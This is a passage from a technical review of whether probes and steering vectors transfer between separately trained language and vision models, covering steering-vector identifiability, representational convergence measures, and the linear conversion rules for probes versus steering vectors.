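They also compared existing pairs of networks, measuring the average error as a share of the largest distance between any two representations. For two pairs of image autoencoders, the error in the compressed representation, which comes before the last layer, was about 10 to 11 per cent after a rigid motion and 4 to 5 per cent after a linear map. For two Pythia models with 160 million parameters, it was 15 per cent after a rigid motion and 13 per cent after a linear map. These figures probably make the match look closer than it is, because the researchers fitted and scored the maps on the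 same data, and because most representations lie much closer together than the two furthest apart. They compared only the final representations of the Pythia models, so the experiment provides no evidence about the middle layers of language models.

### The case against unique steering vectors

The theorem assumes that later layers lose no information, so any change to a hidden state changes the output. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue instead that later layers ignore most directions, and that even within a single model, a trait's steering vector cannot be uniquely determined from the outputs.

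For a small steering strength a, adding a·v to a hidden state changes the logits by approximately a·Jv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the hidden state. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate. Suppose a vector n has no effect on any logit, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

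and v + n steers the model exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of n. All such vectors n together form the null space of J. If a hidden state has d coordinates and J has rank r, meaning that r of its rows are linearly independent, then the null space has d − r dimensions.

In the version of 1 April 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath put r at 57 for Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096) and at 139 for Qwen2.5-3B (d = 2,048). That would make 4,039 dimensions invisible in Llama's outputs and 1,909 in Qwen's. They conclude that no amount of behavioural data can identify a steering vector.

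In an earlier version, the researchers claimed less about the null space and had not estimated its size. They studied formality, politeness and humour, which they scored with lists of typical words and features of style such as sentence length. In the April version, they replaced humour with sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and added the rank estimates. They had originally listed observing a trait in several contexts among the conditions that could restore identifiability, but in the April version they argue that more prompts generally don't help.

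The main experiment has the same design in both versions. In the earlier version, the researchers computed the mean difference v from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message on the same topic. They then added a random orthogonal vector to v and compared texts steered with v and with the sum on 100 new prompts, with ten samples for each. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A d of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Averaged over the traits, d was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, which the researchers took as confirmation that the vectors are equivalent.

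### Does the experiment support the claim?

Adding a random orthogonal vector to v leaves the original push towards formality at full strength, and the added part is unlikely to affect formality. The formality score should therefore stay about the same whether or not J has a null space. The result shows that steering still works when noise is added to the vector. Showing that v is not unique would require a vector that has the same effect but contains little or none of v.

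Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the orthogonal vectors alone, and in the earlier version these achieved between 96 and 102 per cent of v's effect. Steering probably hardly changed the scores, since otherwise a random direction would make text as formal, polite or funny as the vector extracted for that purpose. The researchers describe a difference of 0.022 in formality scores as less than 2.5 per cent, which suggests scores of about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. If unsteered text already scores 0.9, a vector that does nothing will also reach nearly 100 per cent of v's score.

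The researchers also predicted that if the vectors were equivalent, scores under v and the altered vector would correlate strongly across texts. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random sampling of the texts lowers such correlations, so these weak correlations don't refute equivalence, but they don't support it either.

In the April version, the orthogonal vectors alone changed the logits by anywhere from about half as much as v did to just as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that this disturbance may carry "comparable energy" and compare it to turbulence in a steady wind, because it has no consistent direction. This is a reasonable explanation for why the trait scores stayed the same. But their definition of equivalence requires identical outputs for every prompt and every strength, and vectors that change the logits this much do not meet it.

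### How many outputs does one measure?

The size of the null space depends on both the model and the measurements. If a researcher records only a formality score, J has one row, and its null space includes at least 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. With ten scores, the null space still has at least 4,086 dimensions. The full set of logits gives J far more rows than columns, so J could have rank 4,096 and no null space. Most of the apparent freedom in a steering vector may therefore come from measuring its effect with only one score.

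The reported ranks do not establish that the logits respond to only a few dozen directions, because Venkatesh and Kurapath calculated them from the variation in the hidden states, without measuring J. Hidden states may vary mainly along 57 directions while later layers respond strongly to a push along many others. The ranks are also approximate, since they depend on a cutoff below which a direction counts as absent. A direction below the cutoff can still have a small effect that grows with the steering strength.

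More prompts can shrink the null space further. The network is nonlinear, so J differs from prompt to prompt, and a vector is invisible overall only if it is in the null space for every prompt. If each prompt revealed 139 new directions in Qwen, 15 prompts would cover all 2,048. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead assume that every prompt reveals the same 139 directions, so extra prompts would add nothing. The actual overlap is presumably between these extremes. Generated text also provides more evidence, because attention lets later tokens draw on the altered hidden state, including parts of it that had no effect on the next token.

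They also argue that, even without a null space, multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix A and adjusting the next layer to compensate changes the steering vector from v to Av. But this changes the model as well as the vector. It explains why a vector from one network can fail in another, as in the rotation example, but it doesn't change the vector for a given network. In practice, researchers can inspect the hidden states, and a given model, layer and set of prompts determine a single mean-difference vector, even if other vectors would steer the model equally well.

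### Why transfer does not require a unique vector

Suppose that later layers do ignore some direction n, so that v and v + n have the same effect in the source model. Suppose also that a linear map M converts source hidden states into target hidden states so well that both models then give the same outputs, G′(Mh) = G(h), even for steered states. Then

G′(M(h + n)) = G(h + n) = G(h) = G′(Mh),

so the target model ignores Mn as well. Both v and v + n transfer, and it doesn't matter which of them the researcher started with.

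A map fitted to ordinary text is less dependable. The text provides little data about directions in which hidden states rarely vary, so the map could turn a direction that has no effect in the source model into one that affects the target. The mean difference is relatively safe because it is computed from real hidden states and so lies in directions that the data covers. Adding a large component that has no effect in the source model could make transfer worse. Experiments are needed to determine how well steering vectors transfer through such maps between real models.

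Having many equivalent vectors is a bigger problem for the claim that v is the model's concept of honesty or politeness. In a model that ignores the third coordinate, the steering vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, which might suggest that the model treats the two concepts as unrelated. Adding (0, 0, 3) to each vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9. So if a null space exists, the effects of two steering vectors on behaviour alone don't justify drawing conclusions from the angle between them.

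### Are guarantees necessary?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability findings need identification guarantees to generalise. They mean that researchers should state which quantity they are estimating and which alternative explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. A successful steering experiment shows that adding v changes the output on the prompts tested. Saying that the model "represents honesty" along v is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model's own computation uses this direction as a variable. The vector might combine several concepts, or depend on a shortcut that works only on similar prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

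They require different guarantees for different uses. For a yes-or-no classifier, they consider it enough to know the representation up to an invertible matrix and an offset (weak identifiability). For steering, they require a concept's subspace to stay separate from those of other concepts. For editing a single fact, they require individual coordinates to match.

The opposing view is that methods work without such guarantees. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge a method by its results on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Steering vectors induce refusal and probes predict sentiment, although nobody has proved that either is unique. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task justifies confidence only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They point to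 probes that fail on data unlike their training data and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar prompts.

Their examples show that success on one dataset is weak evidence about another, but a theorem helps only if someone can check its assumptions. Nobody has yet shown that the layers after a language model's middle layers are invertible or nearly preserve distances. A researcher with labelled examples can measure a transferred probe's AUROC on the target model, which is better evidence about that model than a guarantee with unverified assumptions. Guarantees would be most valuable where such a test is impossible, for instance when a probe is meant to detect a behaviour the target model has not yet shown.

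## Do separately trained networks converge on similar representations?

No theorem guarantees that the middle layers of two separately trained language models match, so transfer between them depends on what training happens to produce. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared representation, even when they differ in architecture, training data and type of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, photographs and captions are both produced by the same events, and a network that models either well enough will end up modelling the events.

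The hypothesis claims both that networks come to resemble each other and that they converge on a model of reality. The second claim is harder to defend, but transfer requires only the first. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the argument assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations, so that a camera or a caption loses no information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

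### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared a language model with a vision model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the k pictures with the most similar vectors in the vision model, then the k captions with the most similar vectors to its caption in the language model. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second. It can be computed without a map between the models, even when their widths differ.

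The better a language model predicted web text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. Vision models trained on captioned images overlapped most with language models, but this overlap decreased after they were fine-tuned to classify images.

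Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks can represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Regularisation, which favours some solutions over others during training, may narrow the choice further. None of these causes determines the coordinates, so even if the hypothesis is true, it supports mapped transfer but not direct transfer.

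### Similarity measures can disagree

Whether two models count as similar depends on which differences the measure ignores. Mean CCA ignores any invertible linear map. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, ignores only rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of overall scale. To compute its linear version, one subtracts the mean vector in each model and records the inner product K_ij of the vectors for every pair of inputs i and j. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of numbers:

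CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²), where the sums run over all pairs of inputs.

Rotating a representation leaves every inner product unchanged, and rescaling it multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which k neighbours each input has, not on how far away they are.

Suppose model A represents four reviews as (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), and model B multiplies every first coordinate by 4. In A, the nearest neighbour of the first review is the second, at a distance of 1. In B it is the third, at a distance of 2, because the second is now 4 away. The nearest neighbours of the other three reviews also change.

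Suppose models C and D represent each of eight reviews with a single number. In both models, the reviews form four close pairs whose members differ by 0.2. The pairs lie around −3, −1, 1 and 3 in C and, in the same order, around 1, −3, 3 and −1 in D.

| Models | Mean CCA | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C and D | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 1 |

Any linear probe for A has an exact counterpart in B, although no input has the same neighbour in both models. Every input has the same neighbour in C and D, but a threshold at 0 separates the last two pairs from the first two in C, while no single threshold separates them in D, where the two groups alternate along the line. Real comparisons use far more inputs and are less extreme, but high neighbour overlap is not in itself evidence that a probe or steering vector will transfer.

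### How much similarity is due to chance?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that spurious correlations may account for part of the reported alignment. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can get higher alignment scores without being more similar.

When networks are wide and few inputs are compared, even unrelated vectors have a high CKA. For two sets of random, normally distributed vectors with d coordinates and n inputs, the expected value is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 at a width of 4,096 with 1,024 inputs. The expected overlap between the k nearest neighbours in unrelated models is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and the same 1,024 inputs.

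The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 chances of a high score, while two 12-layer models give 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole search over layers. They did this many times to see how high the best score gets when there is no relation. They then set the new zero at the value that only 5 per cent of these shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If this threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

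Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. But the distances between neighbours did not match across models. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They describe this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

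*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into one connected network with the smallest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also rose with capability after the correction, and it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

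The measure is partly local by construction, which makes that correlation less surprising. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

You et al.'s results on distances are more informative. They reduced the weight of a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10 per cent disagreement cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but as it became stricter, the scores also rose less with model capability. More capable models therefore do not seem to agree much better about distances.

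The measured overlap also depends on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison of pictures and captions to up to a million items. With more items to choose from, the nearest neighbour has to be a closer match, and the overlap for k = 1 between language and vision models fell by a factor of 50. It fell by at most a factor of 2 between models of the same kind, including two vision models from different families. The original result may therefore reflect agreement about broad categories. Consistent with this, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) cites work in which overlap stays stable if k is always one hundredth of the sample. For a million items, that is 10,000 neighbours, enough to cover a category as broad as birds.

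These criticisms mostly concern comparisons between language and vision models. Two language models can process identical text, and the smaller drop between models of the same kind suggests that their representations match in finer detail.

### Comparing directions by their effect on the output

All of these measures compare the activations that models produce for their inputs, but steering also depends on how later layers respond when those activations are changed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared this response across 45 models, including 23 language models from five families and 19 image classifiers.

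They gave each word its own vector at a chosen middle layer. To do so, they calculated a Jacobian like the one in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, except that it records effects on the final hidden state instead of the logits. They added up the effects on the same and later tokens and averaged the result over 256 passages from Wikipedia. This gives a matrix J, the average Jacobian. If u is a word's unembedding, adjusted for the final normalisation, the word's vector is

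v = Jᵀu.

Suppose the first coordinate of the final hidden state rises by 1 for each unit added to either of two coordinates of a middle layer's hidden state, and a word's unembedding is (1, 0). The word's vector at the middle layer is then (1, 1). To a first approximation, adding any other vector of the same length there would not raise the word's logit more, averaged over contexts. The vectors of all the words together form what Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space.

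They took 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five families, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of the words' vectors within each model, and compared the resulting tables using CKA. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance, so unrelated models score about 0, and compared models at matching relative depths instead of searching for the best pair of layers. Their scores therefore avoid both problems that Gröger and colleagues identified. The averages below cover pairs of language models from different families, though the test with random weights used only ten models.

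| What the models were compared on | CKA |
|---|---|
| Word vectors at the first block | 0.50 |
| Word vectors at 87 per cent of depth | 0.78 |
| The same, with word labels shuffled | 0.002 |
| The same, after removing word co-occurrence statistics | 0.72 |
| The same, with random weights in all blocks | 0.57 |
| Unembeddings alone | 0.64 |
| Hidden states at 87 per cent of depth | 0.76 |

Much of the similarity is already present in the unembeddings, which even random blocks pass on through the residual stream. The trained blocks raise the score from 0.57 to 0.78, so what the models learned between input and output is also similar. The score increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

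### Steering one model with another's vectors

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' word vectors on 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They tested 56 pairs of source and target models from different families. At the middle layer, steering with a mapped vector made the intended word the most likely next token in 95.5 per cent of cases, compared with 98.2 per cent for the target model's own vector.

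A stricter test is whether the carried vector has the same side effects as the target's own vector. A push towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 2,499 other words, the two vectors' effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 when the vector was carried by a rotation, 0.85 with the best unrestricted linear map, and no correlation with a rotation fitted on mismatched words. Most of the rotation's shortfall came from differences in how much the vectors vary along each model's axes. After Murphy and Brostow evened these out separately in each model, the correlation rose to 0.84.

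A steering vector transferred from one model to another can resemble the target model's own vector and still behave differently than it did in the source model. When the researchers steered each model with its own word vectors, the side effects in two models had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. Anyone who has checked a steering vector's side effects in one model therefore needs to check them again in the next.

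Most steering vectors represent traits rather than words. In a smaller test on four instruction-tuned models, Murphy and Brostow computed mean differences for seven traits and transferred them between models with a rotation fitted on the hidden states of single words. Every trait they could test moved in the right direction. The transferred vectors had on average 57 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vectors, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 38 to 78 per cent.

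The rotation also worked between language and vision, but less well when the target model had not been trained on text. The researchers took the difference between a language model's representations of two object words and added it to the image patches inside Qwen3-VL-2B, which was trained on pictures paired with text. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen named the new object in 87 per cent of tests, compared with 99 per cent when they used its own vector. When they added the vector to one half of a picture of two dogs, the answer changed only for that half. In image classifiers that had never seen text, vectors carried from the language model had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. Vectors carried from the classifiers to the language model had 20 per cent of the effect of the language model's own. About two-thirds of the effect in the classifiers was shared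 by closely related classes, so it was not specific to the intended object.

Image encoders trained without labels were an exception. With a linear classifier on top, their word vectors agreed less with those of language models than the word vectors of encoders with random weights did. Their hidden states still agreed with the language models' hidden states, so similar hidden states do not guarantee a similar response to steering.

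A rotation can match two sets of vectors exactly only if the inner products within each set agree up to scale. Normalisation makes the angles within a model meaningful because it restricts how the residual stream can change without affecting the output, as *SliceGPT*'s use of rotations illustrates, but it doesn't force two models to learn the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the inner products nearly agree because both models learn the same relations between concepts, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but they have not tested this explanation.

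Their method also makes agreement more likely. Each vector is constructed to point towards a single word's logit, and logits are what training constrains most directly. A concept such as deception has no single token, so the results for traits are a better guide to ordinary steering vectors than the results for words.

### Do single neurons and features match?

Two models' representations can match closely after a rotation even when the models share few neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models.

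Arbitrary rotations do not explain this low share. These neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a general rotation would change the output. The models must therefore distribute the same computation differently across their neurons. Some neurons recur more widely, and Huh and colleagues cite "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

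The natural unit to compare may be a direction that combines many neurons. A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions by writing each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and can compare them between models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that this approach adds an assumption to the Platonic hypothesis: that the shared representation is sparse, with only a few concepts active in any one input. The share of features that match is also harder to interpret than the share of neurons that match, because it depends on the size and training of the dictionaries. A feature may lack a counterpart because the two autoencoders differ, rather than the models.

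Independent component analysis (ICA) can also find matching directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that this works when two models' representations are approximately related by an invertible linear map and the ICA step has a stable solution. Rescaling the representations to remove correlations and then applying ICA gives coordinates that nearly match one to one, apart from order and sign. Under these conditions, models can share individual features even if hardly any of their neurons match.

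## How is a probe or steering vector converted for another model?

When a matrix relates two models' hidden states, a researcher can convert a probe or steering vector from one model for use in the other. Probes and steering vectors need different conversions, even if they start as the same list of numbers.

### The two conversion rules

Suppose that a text with hidden state h in the source model has hidden state h′ = Ah in the target model, where A is an invertible matrix. Steering replaces h with h + v. The corresponding state in the target model is

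A(h + v) = Ah + Av = h′ + Av,

so the steering vector for the target model is Av.

A converted probe should give every text the same score as before. Since h = A⁻¹h′, the old score is

w·h = w·(A⁻¹h′) = ((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)·h′.

The last step works because a matrix can move to the other side of an inner product if it is transposed. The probe for the target model is therefore (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The same formula converts unembeddings.

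The two models with identical outputs from the discussion of Roeder and colleagues' theorem are an example. There, A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and one input is represented as (1, 2) in Model 1 and (2, 3) in Model 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2, vector unchanged | Model 2, vector converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (5, −3) | (5, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Score of the input | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Steering vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
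| Change in the logit of a | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Change in the logit of b | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold at 0, the unchanged probe puts the input in the opposite class. Using the steering rule by mistake would be even worse, because it would turn the probe into (10, 2) and give the input a score of 26.

The rules for probes and steering vectors give the same direction if A only rotates, reflects and scales all lengths equally. For a pure rotation, (Aᵀ)⁻¹ equals A, so the two rules are identical. If A also doubles every length, steering vectors become twice as long and probes half as long, but a probe and a steering vector that pointed in the same direction before conversion still do afterward.

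### Angles between concepts

The inner product of a probe and a steering vector is the same in both models. In the example, (5, −3)·(1, 0) and (4, −3)·(2, 1) both equal 5, so steering raises the probe's score by 5 in either model.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, or between two probes, generally changes when they are converted. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal in Model 1. They become (2, 1) and (0, 1) when converted as steering vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.45. They become Model 2's unembeddings of a and b when converted as probes, with a cosine similarity of −0.45. The same pair of concepts can therefore look unrelated, similar or opposed in two models that behave identically. Only rotation, reflection and rescaling preserve all cosine similarities.

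One way to make angles comparable is to replace the ordinary inner product with one that changes along with the coordinates. For instance, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how they vary. For two steering vectors v₁ and v₂, the value of v₁·(Σ⁻¹v₂) does not change under conversion by any invertible A. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product" to relate probing vectors to steering vectors.

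The difference between the rules also affects the word vectors that Murphy and Brostow used for steering. Each vector measures how sensitive a logit is to the hidden state, so it follows the probe rule and becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹v under a change of coordinates. But reproducing the source model's steering effect requires Av. So unless A is a rotation with rescaling, steering each model with its own vector for "dog" will have different side effects, even if the models are otherwise equivalent. This may be one reason the side effects that Murphy and Brostow measured in two models agreed only moderately.

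### Do refitted probes match converted ones?

If two models are exactly related by A, fitting the mean difference v separately in each gives the same result as converting it. The mean of the vectors Ah is A times the mean of the vectors h, so refitting gives Av, as the steering rule requires.

It is also true of the Fisher discriminant, a standard probe that one can calculate directly from the data. It is Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is now the covariance of the hidden states within each class, such as the positive reviews. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for the unrelated variation that the mean difference ignores. In the target model, the covariance is AΣAᵀ, so the discriminant is

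(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Av = (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(Σ⁻¹v),

which is the source model's discriminant converted by the probe rule.

However, Σ has no inverse when there are fewer labelled texts than coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker had this problem, so they used the regularised version (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. In the target model, it becomes

(AΣAᵀ + λI)⁻¹Av = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(Σ + λ(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹v.

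The identity matrix has become (AᵀA)⁻¹, which is a multiple of the identity only if A is a rotation, possibly with reflection and rescaling. If Σ = I, v = (1, 0) and λ = 1 in Model 1, the regularised probe points along (1, 0), and the probe rule leaves that direction unchanged in Model 2. But a probe fitted in Model 2 with the same λ points along (4, 1). As λ grows, the refitted probe moves from the direction given by the probe rule towards that of Av, which is the direction given by the steering rule.

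The difference matters in practice. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had λ near the average within-class variance, which gives the identity matrix as much weight in the formula as the covariance. Logistic regression with a penalty on the length of w has the same property. Two separately fitted probes can therefore fail to correspond even in linearly equivalent models, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence that the models represent a concept differently.

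### Estimating the map

For real models, A is unknown and the relation is only approximate. Researchers estimate the relation from hidden states that the two models produce for the same texts, usually by looking for a matrix M and an offset b such that Mh + b is close to h′. M can be rectangular, so the two models' hidden states can have different widths.

Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimise the total squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M. The penalty matters because M has so many entries. When the source model is Llama-3.1-8B, M has 4,096 entries for each of the thousands of coordinates it predicts in the target model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 unlabelled texts, made by using 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once in full and once cut in half. They chose the strength of the penalty on 3,200 other texts.

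Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, and its map can be computed directly. One multiplies the two models' centred hidden states together to get a table of covariances, uses the singular value decomposition to write this table as USVᵀ, and discards S, which holds the amounts of stretching, to leave the map UVᵀ. If the models' widths differ, the map matches as many dimensions as the narrower model has and ignores the rest. Restricting the map in this way gives it less freedom to fit noise, and the same rule converts both probes and steering vectors. However, the map can't correct for directions that one model stretches more than the other.

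The map can also be an autoencoder or another nonlinear network T. It trains on the same kind of paired hidden states but usually needs more of them, because it can fit more complicated relations. With a nonlinear map, the converted steering vector T(h + v) − T(h) depends on the hidden state h as well as the original vector v, so it may be different for every text.

Another method fits the map on unembeddings, which are part of the model's weights, so it requires a list of shared tokens instead of a set of texts. Murphy and Brostow found 13,369 common English words that were single tokens in all five of their model families. If B maps one model's unembeddings to the other's, the map for final representations is (Bᵀ)⁻¹. In the example, B has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), and (Bᵀ)⁻¹ is exactly A. For a middle layer, one must first trace the unembeddings back through the network, as Murphy and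 Brostow did with their average Jacobian. This again requires running text through the models.

### Why a probe needs the reverse map

Between models of different widths, M has no inverse, so (Mᵀ)⁻¹ does not exist. The solution is to fit a second map, R, from the target model's hidden states back to the source model's. To score a text in the target model, one can convert its hidden state h′ to Rh′ + c, where c is the offset, and apply the original probe:

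w·(Rh′ + c) = (Rᵀw)·h′ + w·c.

The converted probe is Rᵀw, where R is the reverse map and w is the old probe. If R = A⁻¹, this equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The constant w·c matters only if a monitor keeps its old threshold. For steering, the offset cancels because it is the same before and after the steering vector is added.

Two maps fitted separately by regression are not inverses of each other, even when the models have equal widths. Suppose each model had a single coordinate with variance 1, and the correlation between them was 0.7. The best linear prediction would multiply by 0.7 in either direction, so a round trip would return 0.49 of the original value. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training both maps together, with a penalty when the round trip fails to return the original state. To convert a sparse autoencoder,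 the paper uses the reverse map for the weights that detect a feature in the hidden state and the forward map for the weights that add the feature back.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how much the choice of rule matters. For probes, they measured how much of the target model's own probing performance a converted probe kept, counting only AUROC above 0.5. Probes from Llama and Qwen kept 86 to 91 per cent of it in Gemma under the probe rule, but only −10 to 17 per cent under the steering rule, which is close to chance. Mean differences from Gemma had 62 to 81 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own vector when converted by the steering rule, but only −13 to 7 per cent when converted by the probe rule. The steering rule did less damage to probes converted between Llama and Qwen, which kept 62 to 86 per cent, compared with 81 to 91 per cent under the probe rule. This suggests that the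 relation between those two models is closer to a rotation, at least in the directions that matter for these concepts.

### Which layers correspond?

Using a map also requires choosing a layer in each model. The simplest approach is to use layers at the same relative depth, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one whose hidden states correlated most strongly with those of the fixed layer on a small sample of text. They paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of the 9B version.

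The choice of layer seems to matter more for steering than for probing. In the 32-layer Llama model, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering with the mean difference changed the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one by 0.455 at layer 10, but by only 0.011 at layer 28. A researcher who picks a poorly matched layer could therefore find that a probe transfers and a steering vector doesn't, even if the two models represent the concept in the same way.

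### Describing texts by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid the need to fit a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of inputs, the anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))).

With 300 anchors, every input has 300 coordinates, whatever the width of the model. Each coordinate corresponds to the same anchor in both models, so a probe trained on r(x) in one can be applied directly to r(x) in the other. The method needs no labels for the target model, only its hidden states for the anchors. The anchors don't have to be identical texts in both models, and Moschella and colleagues also used translations of the same reviews. Bakker and Louizos use the angle instead of its cosine, and join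 the hidden states of all layers into one vector so they don't have to match layers between models.

This conversion is exact if the two models' hidden states differ only by rotation, reflection and rescaling. Moschella and colleagues assume this and support the assumption with experiments. In one, they compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors, on about 20,000 words. The original vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. Conversion with 300 random anchors raised this to 0.86. The lists of each word's ten nearest neighbours matched less closely, with a Jaccard similarity (shared words divided by all words in either list) of 0.34 to 0.39.

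Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not justify the assumption, since it allows the models to differ by any invertible matrix, including one that changes angles. In the example pair, two inputs are 45 degrees apart in Model 1, at (1, 2) and (3, 1), but 23 degrees apart in Model 2, at (2, 3) and (6, 4). A text's relative representation can therefore differ between models whose outputs are identical. Shifting all the hidden states also changes the angles, though Moschella and colleagues expect the normalisation in many networks to keep the states centred. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) still makes the assumption, on the grounds that random differences in training produce only rotations, reflections and rescaling.

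Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with a measure that any invertible matrix and any shift leave unchanged. If μ is the mean hidden state and Σ the covariance, the similarity between a state h and an anchor a is

(h − μ)·(Σ⁻¹(a − μ)).

The matrix A cancels for the same reason as in the Fisher discriminant, and here too the invariance is no longer exact if one adds a multiple of the identity to Σ to get a stable inverse. The researchers also replaced random anchors with learned mixtures of texts. Their classifiers transferred between language models much better than with the original method, but the researchers changed both the anchors and the similarity measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

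Relative representations are less convenient for steering because a change in the list of similarities cannot be added directly to a hidden state. One would first have to find a vector that produces this change when added to the target model's hidden state.

### What does successful stitching show?

Researchers can also test a map with model stitching, in which the front layers of one network process the input, the map converts the resulting hidden states, and the back layers of another network produce the output. Both networks stay frozen while researchers fit the map. If the combined model performs well, the back layers can use what the front layers computed.

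Chen and colleagues stitched language models of different sizes in this way. On web text, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium had a loss of 2.77 (lower is better). When the front half of the small model fed into the back half of the medium one, the loss was 3.08, about the same as the small model alone. For Gemma 2, the combination of the 2B and 9B models had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

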